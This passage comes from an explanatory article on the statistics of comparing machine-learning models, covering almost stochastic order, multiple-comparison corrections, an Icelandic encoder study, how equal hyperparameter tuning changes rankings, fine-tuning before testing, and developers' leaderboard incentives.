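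ε = ∫ over t with A(t) < B(t) of (A(t) − B(t))² dt / ∫ over all t of (A(t) − B(t))² dt

The ratio is 0 if A is at least as good as B everywhere, and 1 if B is at least as good as A everywhere. Suppose that A's runs score 79, 84, 85, 86 and 87, and B's score 80, 82, 83, 84 and 85. Pairing the scores from lowest to highest and subtracting B's from A's gives differences of −1, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The ratio is therefore 1/(1 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4), or about 0.06, which means A is close to dominating B. The test adds a margin for sampling error to this ratio, and A counts as better if the total is below 0.5.

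Squaring the differences gives collapsed runs a lot of weight. If A's lowest run had scored 60 instead of 79, the ratio would be 400/416, or 0.96, and B would come close to dominating. Something similar happened when Dror and colleagues compared training a network to recognise names with and without a form of dropout. Dropout gave a higher average (88.5 to 87.7), median and maximum, but its worst run scored 1.2, against 55.5 without dropout, and the test favoured training without it. That result is sensible for someone who has to use whatever a single run produces, but less so for someone who can spot a collapsed run and restart it.

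In the paper's 510 comparisons of text-labelling networks, the test found a winner every time, while a test for strict stochastic order found one in only 1%. But when the paper compared score distributions with slightly noisy copies of themselves, 95% of the ratios lay between 0.40 and 0.63, so a cut-off of 0.5 would leave little protection against false positives if the margin is small. The scores in the 510 comparisons came from many hyperparameter configurations as well as many seeds, so they show which network does better across a range of settings, not which is better after tuning.

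In *deep-significance*, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) recommend a stricter cut-off of 0.2. In their simulations, the test then produced no more false positives than the t-test and several other standard tests, but it missed more real differences. If the distribution of the scores is known, they advise using a test designed for it.

For more than two models, it is hard to find one cut-off that gives a consistent ranking. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) instead ranks each model by its violation ratio against all the others, which requires no cut-off.

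### What each method treats as random

The methods can disagree about the same models because they allow for different sources of variation:

| Method | Treated as random | Treated as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | Test examples | The two trained models |
| t-test on retrains | Whatever changed between runs | Everything else, including a shared test set |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | Runs and test examples | The chosen configurations, if there was one search |
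| Probability of outperforming | Whatever changed between runs, ideally including splits and searches | Everything else |
| Almost stochastic order | Whatever changed between scores | Everything else |

The hierarchical bootstrap is probably the best choice for comparing released models on a fixed test set with a few retrains. A t-test is adequate if every run has a new data split, although overlap between the splits makes the runs less independent than the test assumes.

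### Combining results from several tasks

A comparison over several tasks can rank models by their average score, their average rank or the number of tasks they win. In this invented example, each method picks a different model:

| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **91.0** | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| 2 | **86.0** | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| 3 | 78.0 | **79.0** | 78.5 |
| 4 | 61.0 | 62.0 | **70.0** |
| Average score | 79.0 | 79.3 | **80.9** |
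| Average rank | 2.00 | **1.75** | 2.25 |
| Wins | **2** | 1 | 1 |

C has the highest average score because of one task. Average scores give the most weight to tasks on which models differ widely, and they mix units if one task uses accuracy and another a correlation. Ranks avoid both problems, but a lead of half a point counts the same as a lead of eight. Ranks also depend on which other models are compared. Without C, A and B would have the same average rank. Counting wins ignores everything below first place, and the result can depend on differences much smaller than the noise.

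The safest approach is to publish the scores on every task and choose beforehand how to summarize them. A reader who cares about one kind of task should look at the scores for that kind rather than a summary.

Some significance tests treat the tasks as the sample. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that the usual ones, the Wilcoxon and Friedman tests, have little power with the three to five datasets common in machine learning. With five tasks, a two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot be significant at the 5% level even if one model wins every task, because one of two equally good models would do so 2 times in 32, or 6.25% of the time. Another option is to test each task separately and accept a model as better only if it improves on all of them. This works well for a handful of tasks but becomes very strict for many.

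Szymański and Gorman (2020) fit a Bayesian model to cross-validation results from several datasets to estimate the probability that one system will do better than another and the probability that the two are practically equivalent. A significance test cannot provide the second probability, since a non-significant result may only mean that there was too little data.

### Correcting for many comparisons

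Each additional test is another chance of a false positive. If two equally good models are compared with eleven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.45% for each of the eleven. This reduces power, so in the opening example, 80% power would require 61 runs per model instead of 36.

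The number of tests grows quickly with the number of models. Thirty models form 435 pairs, and comparing each pair on eleven tasks takes 4,785 tests. If all the models were equally good, about 240 of these tests would be significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction would reduce the permitted error rate to about 0.001% per test, which is too small to measure with a bootstrap of 1,000 draws. Researchers can run fewer tests by deciding in advance which comparisons matter, such as one new model against one established model. Bouthillier and colleagues say that the choice of a winner in competitions with hundreds of entries is bound to be somewhat arbitrary.

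### Thirty Icelandic encoders

Einarsson's study of Icelandic models, from October 2026, follows most of the steps described so far. It covers 30 encoders with 12 million to a billion parameters. Encoders represent text for tasks such as classification and labelling rather than generating it. The main aims were to find out whether new models trained on open data are better than IceBERT, the standard Icelandic encoder since 2022, and whether it helps to start pretraining from the weights of an existing model, which Einarsson calls a warm start. Most of the warm starts used the English model Ettin.

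Every encoder went through the same procedure on eleven tasks:

1. **Search:** most models started with three learning rates, chosen according to their size. Einarsson ran each rate with one seed and compared the scores on development data. Except on WinoGrande, the search went on past the edge of the grid if the best rate was there, which happened in 132 of 161 cases on the newer tasks.
2. **Retraining:** most tasks had five runs with different seeds at the chosen rate. Part-of-speech tagging had one run for each of ten data folds, and WinoGrande had three seeds for each of five folds.
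3. **Decision:** a hierarchical bootstrap with 1,000 draws resampled pretraining seeds where there were several, then fine-tuning seeds, then test examples. Differences between models used the same draws of test examples.

The billion-parameter model trained from scratch was significantly better than IceBERT on all eleven tasks. Einarsson ranked a warm-started model of the same size on ten tasks, and it had the highest average on each.

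The question-answering results show how much pairing helps. The base-size model with a warm start scored 56.5, and the same design trained from scratch scored 54.4, each with an interval of ±1.5 points. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the paired difference of 2.1 points runs from 1.3 to 3.0, so the warm start is clearly better. If the two errors had been independent, the interval for the difference would have been about ±2.1 points, and the result would have been borderline.

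Two collapsed runs had the opposite effect. In a grammatical error detection task, one of the five runs of an older Icelandic model, IceBERT-XLMR-IC3, predicted no errors. The model averaged 64.2 with an interval of ±7.8 points, while most other models had intervals of about ±1. Without that run, it averaged 68.0. One run of the large warm-started model also collapsed, which lowered that model's average from 71.2 to 69.4 and widened its interval to ±3.5. Einarsson keeps both runs in the main results and gives the averages without them in the appendix.

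Rerunning IceBERT also cut the best new model's lead in recognising names from 4.0 points to 1.3. The new model scored 95.4, while IceBERT scored 94.1 in this study and 91.4 in its original paper.

### Sources of error outside the intervals

The search varied only the learning rate. The batch size was 32 for every model, and each task had a fixed maximum number of epochs, so a model that needed other settings may have scored lower than it could have. The number of trials also differed, because models whose best learning rate was at the edge of the range tried got extra trials, and on the five original tasks, Einarsson's own large and billion-parameter models started with between three and seven learning rates.

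The intervals don't show how much the results depend on the chosen learning rate, because there was only one search per model and task, with one seed. A check in the appendix gives some indication. Einarsson had reused learning rates from models with more training for two base-size models that had seen little Icelandic text, and then repeated the search for these two models on two tasks. Three of the four rates changed. In judging whether sentences are grammatical, the score of the model trained from scratch rose from 52.7 to 56.3, and the advantage of the warm start fell from 8.2 points to 6.5. In question answering, the rate chosen by the new search lowered the warm-started model's test score from 56.5 to 55.8.

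Variation from pretraining is also missing for the larger models, which had one pretraining seed each. Einarsson pretrained the large model from scratch a second time with the same recipe and seed. The two versions were within 0.1 points of each other on three tasks, but the second scored 3.1 points higher on grammaticality, with an interval from 0.02 to 6.1. This difference is significant by the study's own test, even though the recipe was the same. A large warm-started model outscores the first copy by 3.3 points on this task and the second by only 0.2, which weakens conclusions about the value of a warm start at this size. The three smallest sizes had two pretraining seeds for the main comparison, but resampling two values captures only about 70% of the standard error of their average.

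The paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons, but this hardly affects its broadest findings. Among 170 comparisons between a warm start and training from scratch on the same amount of text, 104 significantly favoured the warm start and none favoured training from scratch. Chance alone would produce about four in each direction. Single results whose interval only just excludes zero are much less certain.

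Claims that one model is "not significantly worse" than another need the most caution, because low power makes them easier to obtain. Einarsson claims, for example, that a base-size warm start needs only an eighth of the Icelandic text to match training from scratch on four tasks. On grammaticality, the warm-started model was 4.3 points behind, with an interval from −8.7 to +0.2. This interval implies a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the comparison had 80% power only for true deficits of about 6.4 points or more. Einarsson acknowledges that the claim is weakest for this task.

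## How tuning and retraining change the rankings

Better tuning usually raises every model's score, so it changes a ranking only when the lower model's gain exceeds the higher model's by more than the original gap between them. In the comparison by Halfon and colleagues, Llama led Mistral by 57 points on classification under the shared default. Separate searches added 9 points to Llama's score and 63 to Mistral's, so Llama stayed first. PiSSA's much smaller lead over plain LoRA almost disappeared when each method had its own learning rate.

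### Older designs with equal tuning

An early case comes from language models trained from scratch on a single corpus. They were usually compared by perplexity, roughly the number of words that remain plausible at each step, so lower is better. In published results, two newer designs had overtaken the standard one, the LSTM. These were the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which an automated search had found among thousands of candidates.

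Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, gave all three designs the same number of weights and the same automated tuner. It searched six or seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, weight decay and several kinds of dropout, and took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. These are the test perplexities for models with 24 to 28 million weights:

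| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier published result | Penn Treebank, tuned | Wikitext-2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | **58.3** | **65.9** |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | **64.0** | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM went from last place to first on Penn Treebank. On a third corpus, Enwik8, the LSTM and the RHN tied and NAS came last, but training there was much shorter than in the original RHN work.

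Melis and colleagues also retrained the best configurations with new seeds. Scores varied by about 0.4 on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2, and the team concluded that a gap of 1.0 is robust. The LSTM's lead over NAS on Penn Treebank is only a little larger than that, while its lead over the RHN is nearly four times as large. They explain the reversal by suggesting that the RHN's developers had probably tuned it thoroughly already, so it had less to gain. Its perplexity fell by 3.2, compared with 10.7 for the LSTM.

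Earlier papers had reused Penn Treebank settings on Wikitext-2. When Melis and colleagues did this with a one-layer LSTM, its perplexity was 76.3 instead of 65.9. With those settings, the LSTM would have come last, behind the tuned RHN and NAS.

BERT's lead over two earlier pretrained models, GPT-1 and ELMo, also had several causes. BERT learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. GPT-1 predicts each word from the text before it, and ELMo combines a left-to-right model with a right-to-left one. BERT's developers credited its success largely to the two-sided training, but BERT also had more training text than the others.

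Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023), in *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP*, pretrained all three again on BERT's data with the same type of network, and fine-tuned all the weights. For every model and task, they tried seven learning rates, two batch sizes and three seeds, or 42 runs. The table gives average GLUE test scores:

| Model | Originally published | Matched conditions | Matched, a fifth of the pretraining |
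|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| GPT-1 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| ELMo | 70.3 | 76.8 | Not reported |
| Two GPT-1-type models, one for each direction | Not applicable | 76.3 | 75.9 |

BERT was still the best single model, but its lead over ELMo shrank from 8.8 to 1.2 points, and ELMo moved ahead of GPT-1. With a fifth of the pretraining, BERT's lead over GPT-1 nearly disappeared, and the pair of models beat BERT. But the pair and the new ELMo each use two networks of BERT's size, so the models in these comparisons do not use equal compute.

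Each model's test score comes from its best validation run, without retraining, so small gaps are uncertain. GPT-1's MNLI score of 87.4 also looks like a misprint, because it is higher than the published score of the much larger BERT-large (86.7), and the pair that includes the same kind of model scores only 83.7. If the true figure was about 82, BERT's lead over GPT-1 under matched conditions was 3.3 points rather than 2.6.

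Nityasya and colleagues attribute most of ELMo's improvement to the larger corpus, the newer type of network and fine-tuning all the weights. They made these changes together with the new hyperparameter search, so the experiment does not show how much the search contributed.

### ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3 on the same French text

ModernBERT's narrow lead over DeBERTaV3 on GLUE could be due to factors other than its design, including a possibly larger search budget and its pretraining data, which its developers did not disclose. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) removed the difference in data by pretraining a French ModernBERT on the same public corpus as an existing French DeBERTaV3. They also pretrained a second French ModernBERT on a larger, more carefully filtered corpus, and included a French RoBERTa-type model pretrained on the first corpus.

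They tuned the hyperparameters for every model and task and averaged five seeds with the best configuration:

| Task | RoBERTa type | DeBERTaV3 type | ModernBERT, same text | ModernBERT, filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising names | 91.99 | **93.40** | 92.03 | 91.80 |
| Question answering | 80.39 | **83.04** | 81.34 | 81.11 |
| Classifying reviews | 95.07 | **95.63** | 95.18 | 95.04 |
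| Detecting paraphrases | 92.00 | **93.06** | 92.79 | 92.55 |
| Inference between sentences | 81.75 | **84.82** | 83.28 | 83.66 |

DeBERTaV3 came first on all five tasks. If the published "±" figures are standard deviations, its lead over the ModernBERT trained on the same text is at least 3.9 standard errors on four tasks but only 1.2 on the paraphrase task. These standard errors reflect only variation between seeds, not variation from the hyperparameter search or the choice of test examples.

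ModernBERT was pretrained on about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), more than three times DeBERTaV3's 275 billion, but needed only about half the computing time, 1,300 GPU hours against roughly 2,700. DeBERTaV3 is the better choice for accuracy and ModernBERT for speed. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of architecture, because ModernBERT's pretraining task is to predict hidden words, while DeBERTaV3's is to spot words that another network has replaced.

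Comparing the two ModernBERT versions gives an estimate of how much the pretraining text matters. Their scores differ by less than 0.4 points on every task in the table, and the version trained on filtered text scored higher on only one. On most tasks, changing the model design made a larger difference than changing the pretraining text.

It would be tempting to conclude that the undisclosed data explain ModernBERT's lead in English, but the French study also differed from the English one in fine-tuning. In French, both models had a new search, whereas in English only ModernBERT did. Separating the two effects takes four comparisons:

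| | Unequal fine-tuning searches | Equal fine-tuning searches |
|---|---|---|
| **Each model's own pretraining data** | Lead 1 | Lead 2 |
| **The same pretraining data** | Lead 3 | Lead 4 |

Lead 1 minus lead 2 is the effect of the fine-tuning search, and lead 2 minus lead 4 is the effect of the pretraining data. The published English result is a lead 1, and Antoun and colleagues measured lead 4 in French. Without lead 2, we can't tell how much each effect contributed. Lead 2 is also the relevant figure for choosing between the released English models, because those models already include the effects of their pretraining data.

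The French study gives a reason to expect fine-tuning settings to affect the comparison. Unlike the older designs, ModernBERT sometimes failed to converge on question answering, and the final ModernBERT models were particularly sensitive to the learning rate. Using one learning rate for all models could easily have made DeBERTaV3's advantage look larger.

### The same practice before the test

Pretraining data can also prepare a model for a particular kind of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating. A model trained on multiple-choice questions has an advantage on a multiple-choice benchmark even if it never saw the benchmark's own questions.

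Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the same pretraining compute, models released after November 2023 scored 7.3 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer significant.

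Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested their explanation by deliberately creating such a lead. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 ahead on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned both groups, which reduced each lead to 0.6 points. They used standard hyperparameters and checked that these did not systematically favour the older models.

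*Train-before-Test* extends this method to whole rankings. Zhang and colleagues took 61 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. For each model and benchmark, the procedure was:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA for five epochs, once with each of three learning rates (0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005).
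2. Keep the checkpoint with the best score on separate validation data.
3. Score that checkpoint on the test data. If fine-tuning brought no improvement, use the original model's score.

They then ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Fine-tuning raised the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings of the 61 models from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in opposite orders fell on average from 24% to 12%, or from about 440 to 220 of the 1,830 pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Giving the models five solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them raised the average tau only to 0.61.

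Agreement improved most for NQ-Open, a benchmark of factual questions without answer choices. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

Much of the agreement comes from large models beating small ones. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, fine-tuning still increased agreement, but it was much lower:

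| Parameters | Average tau, original models | Average tau, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still rank 36% of model pairs differently after fine-tuning. Someone choosing between models of this size should therefore fine-tune the candidates on their own task rather than rely on a ranking from another task.

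### Three learning rates and no repeated runs

The study includes 1,464 final models, one for each combination of model and benchmark, and reports no retraining with new seeds. Zhang and colleagues tested whether noise from the test examples could explain the result. When they treated differences that were not significant as ties, average agreement between benchmark rankings still rose from 0.58 before fine-tuning to 0.77 after. This check does not cover variation between training runs. Seed noise would mostly be independent across benchmarks and would make rankings disagree, so averaging several runs would probably have raised the agreement further.

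The learning rates are a more serious limitation. The paper does not report which of the three rates worked best, so readers can't tell how often the best one was at an edge of the grid. The highest rate, 0.00005, is the lowest in the LoRA grid of Halfon and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues often found the best rates for plain LoRA between 0.0002 and 0.001. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the LoRA matrices by a scaling factor of 4 rather than 1, which makes up for some of the difference, but many of the models, especially the small ones, would probably have done better with a higher rate.

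If the learning rates in the grid were too low for some models on every benchmark, those models would consistently rank too low, which could also make the benchmark rankings agree. One result suggests that this is not the main explanation for the agreement. Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of models without instruction tuning on texts from 2025, before any fine-tuning. The resulting ranking, which no fine-tuning learning rate could have affected, had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning.

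The search budgets also differed slightly. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each instruction-tuned model both with and without chat formatting, then kept the version that did better on validation data. This gave instruction-tuned models twice as many chances as the others. The advantage is probably small, but it could matter when an instruction-tuned model and its original version are nearly tied.

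### Objections to training before testing

A high rank after fine-tuning doesn't mean a model is ready to use. Zhang and colleagues agree and recommend reporting the original score alongside the fine-tuned one.

The result also depends on the training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked mathematics problems. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection. Using a benchmark's official training set doesn't always solve this problem, because that set can differ from the test. For example, MMLU's training set contains many reading-comprehension questions, while its test is about knowledge.

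This is a strong objection to treating a fine-tuned score as a fixed property of a model, but a weaker one to the ranking, because the experiment used a single model. If a better collection raises all models' scores by similar amounts, their order stays the same. A direct test would fine-tune several models on each collection and compare the rankings.

Wang and Heckel propose an alternative that needs only one labelled example. They first use reinforcement learning on this example to teach the model the format of the task. The model then answers each of the benchmark's questions several times, and further training rewards answers that match the majority. Changing the labelled example moved the MATH500 score by less than one point. This is not quite comparable with the 16 points, which came from changing the whole source of the data.

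The method trains models on the test questions but not their answers. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were nearly the same. They also applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original model. After the extra training, the gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. The published scores came from several papers, so differences in testing may explain part of the initial gap.

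Many benchmarks have no training data. The mathematics competition AIME, for example, has only 30 questions a year. Zhang and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks include fine-tuning data. They also argue that the problem lies with providers who do not allow fine-tuning, and that a ranking based on it would give them a reason to change. This doesn't help anyone who has to compare such models now, though it may be right in the long run. They respond to concerns about the extra work by arguing that fewer benchmarks are needed if the rankings agree. This works for choosing between a small model and a large one, but it is unconvincing for models of similar size because agreement is low at 7 to 8 billion parameters.

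### Developers' incentives

If a benchmark fine-tunes every model before testing, developers have less to gain from preparing their models for it. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, worked this out as a game. The organiser of a benchmark first decides on an amount of fine-tuning Δ for every model. Each developer i then chooses an amount of extra preparation eᵢ. A model's score v depends on its underlying ability θᵢ and on its total preparation, and the developer's payoff is

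reward for the model's rank − cost of eᵢ

where the score that determines the rank is v(θᵢ, Δ + eᵢ).

In a Nash equilibrium, no developer can do better by changing only their own choice. The paper proves that, if such an equilibrium exists here, nobody does any extra preparation and the models rank by ability. The developer of the last-ranked model gains nothing from preparation that leaves it last, so they do none. The next developer up then has no need to defend their position, and the same reasoning applies to each developer above them.

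This equilibrium exists only if overtaking is never worth the cost. For every rank r below the first, the condition is

cost of overtaking the model above ≥ reward for rank r − 1 − reward for rank r

When overtaking a competitor takes little effort, there is no equilibrium, and some developer always has a reason to change their preparation. The abstract applies this to "current benchmarks" in general, but the theorem applies only to benchmarks where overtaking takes little effort.

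Fine-tuning by the organiser makes it harder for one model to overtake another through extra training, because further training brings smaller and smaller gains. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen2.5 on WinoGrande and fitted a curve to the scores. Without fine-tuning by the organiser, 18 extra training steps were enough for one model to overtake another. When the organiser first fine-tuned every model for 3,000 steps, overtaking took 384,668 extra steps.

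The second figure is an extrapolation to more than 100 times the longest training run in the experiment, so its exact size means little. The formula behind the curves shows why it is so large. Suppose that two models have the same minimum and maximum scores, and that the weaker one needs e₀ extra steps to catch up when Δ is zero. If the weaker model improves γ times as fast as the stronger one, the steps it needs after Δ steps for both are

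e = (1 + e₀)(1 + Δ)^(1/γ) − (1 + Δ)

In an example from the paper, e₀ is 13.7 and γ is 0.33. After only four steps for both models, the weaker one would need about 1,900 more to catch up. If moving up a rank were worth 1,000 steps, four steps would be enough to discourage the attempt to catch up. With γ equal to 1, however, e grows only in proportion to 1 + Δ, and discouraging the attempt would take about 72 steps.

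The proof assumes that developers know one another's abilities, that scores contain no noise, and that a stronger model's advantage in training does not shrink at higher target scores. It also assumes that developers prepare a model only by giving it more of the training that the organiser provides. A developer could instead adapt a model to the organiser's fixed learning rates, which would help even after long fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues describe the method as useful but imperfect, and suggest studying noisy scores and uncertainty about competitors next.

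### When close models swap and distant ones do not

Chance can easily reverse two models of nearly equal quality, while a large gap usually disappears only if the procedure treats one model much worse than the other. Take the example from the previous section, with five retrains for each model and a standard error of 0.76 points for the difference between them. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the worse model scores higher is:

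| True lead of the better model | Equal treatment | Procedure favours the worse model by 1 point | Procedure favours it by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 35% | 82% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.8 points | 15% | 60% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 points | 0.4% | 9% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 points | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% | 50% |

More retraining reduces the errors in the second column but not those in the last column, where every run repeats the same unfair treatment. An advantage of one point could come from a larger search budget or, as in the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, from tuning one model on the test data. An advantage of five points or more usually requires a poor learning rate, collapsed runs or very different preparation for the task.

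Even models that are far apart can swap ranks, as Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B did in mathematics when both used a learning rate that made Qwen's training fail. The LSTM's gain when it overtook the RHN was also much larger than the variation between seeds.

Models of the same size are particularly hard to rank without fine-tuning them. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model by varying its pretraining task and data. They fine-tuned all 50 and tested whether they could have predicted the better model in each of the 1,225 pairs. Choosing the model with the lower ordinary perplexity was wrong in 62% to 67% of pairs, depending on the type of task, which is worse than guessing. Perplexity had predicted the order well in *Train-before-Test*, but those models differed greatly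 in size. The varied pretraining tasks may also have contributed to the failure, because ordinary perplexity favours models pretrained to predict the next word.

A classifier that combined five indicators, including scores with worked examples in the prompt, correctly predicted which model would score higher after fine-tuning in about three quarters of the pairs. It was least reliable when the fine-tuned scores were close. Zeng and colleagues suggest using such predictions to narrow the candidates, leaving the closest models for a full comparison with fine-tuning.
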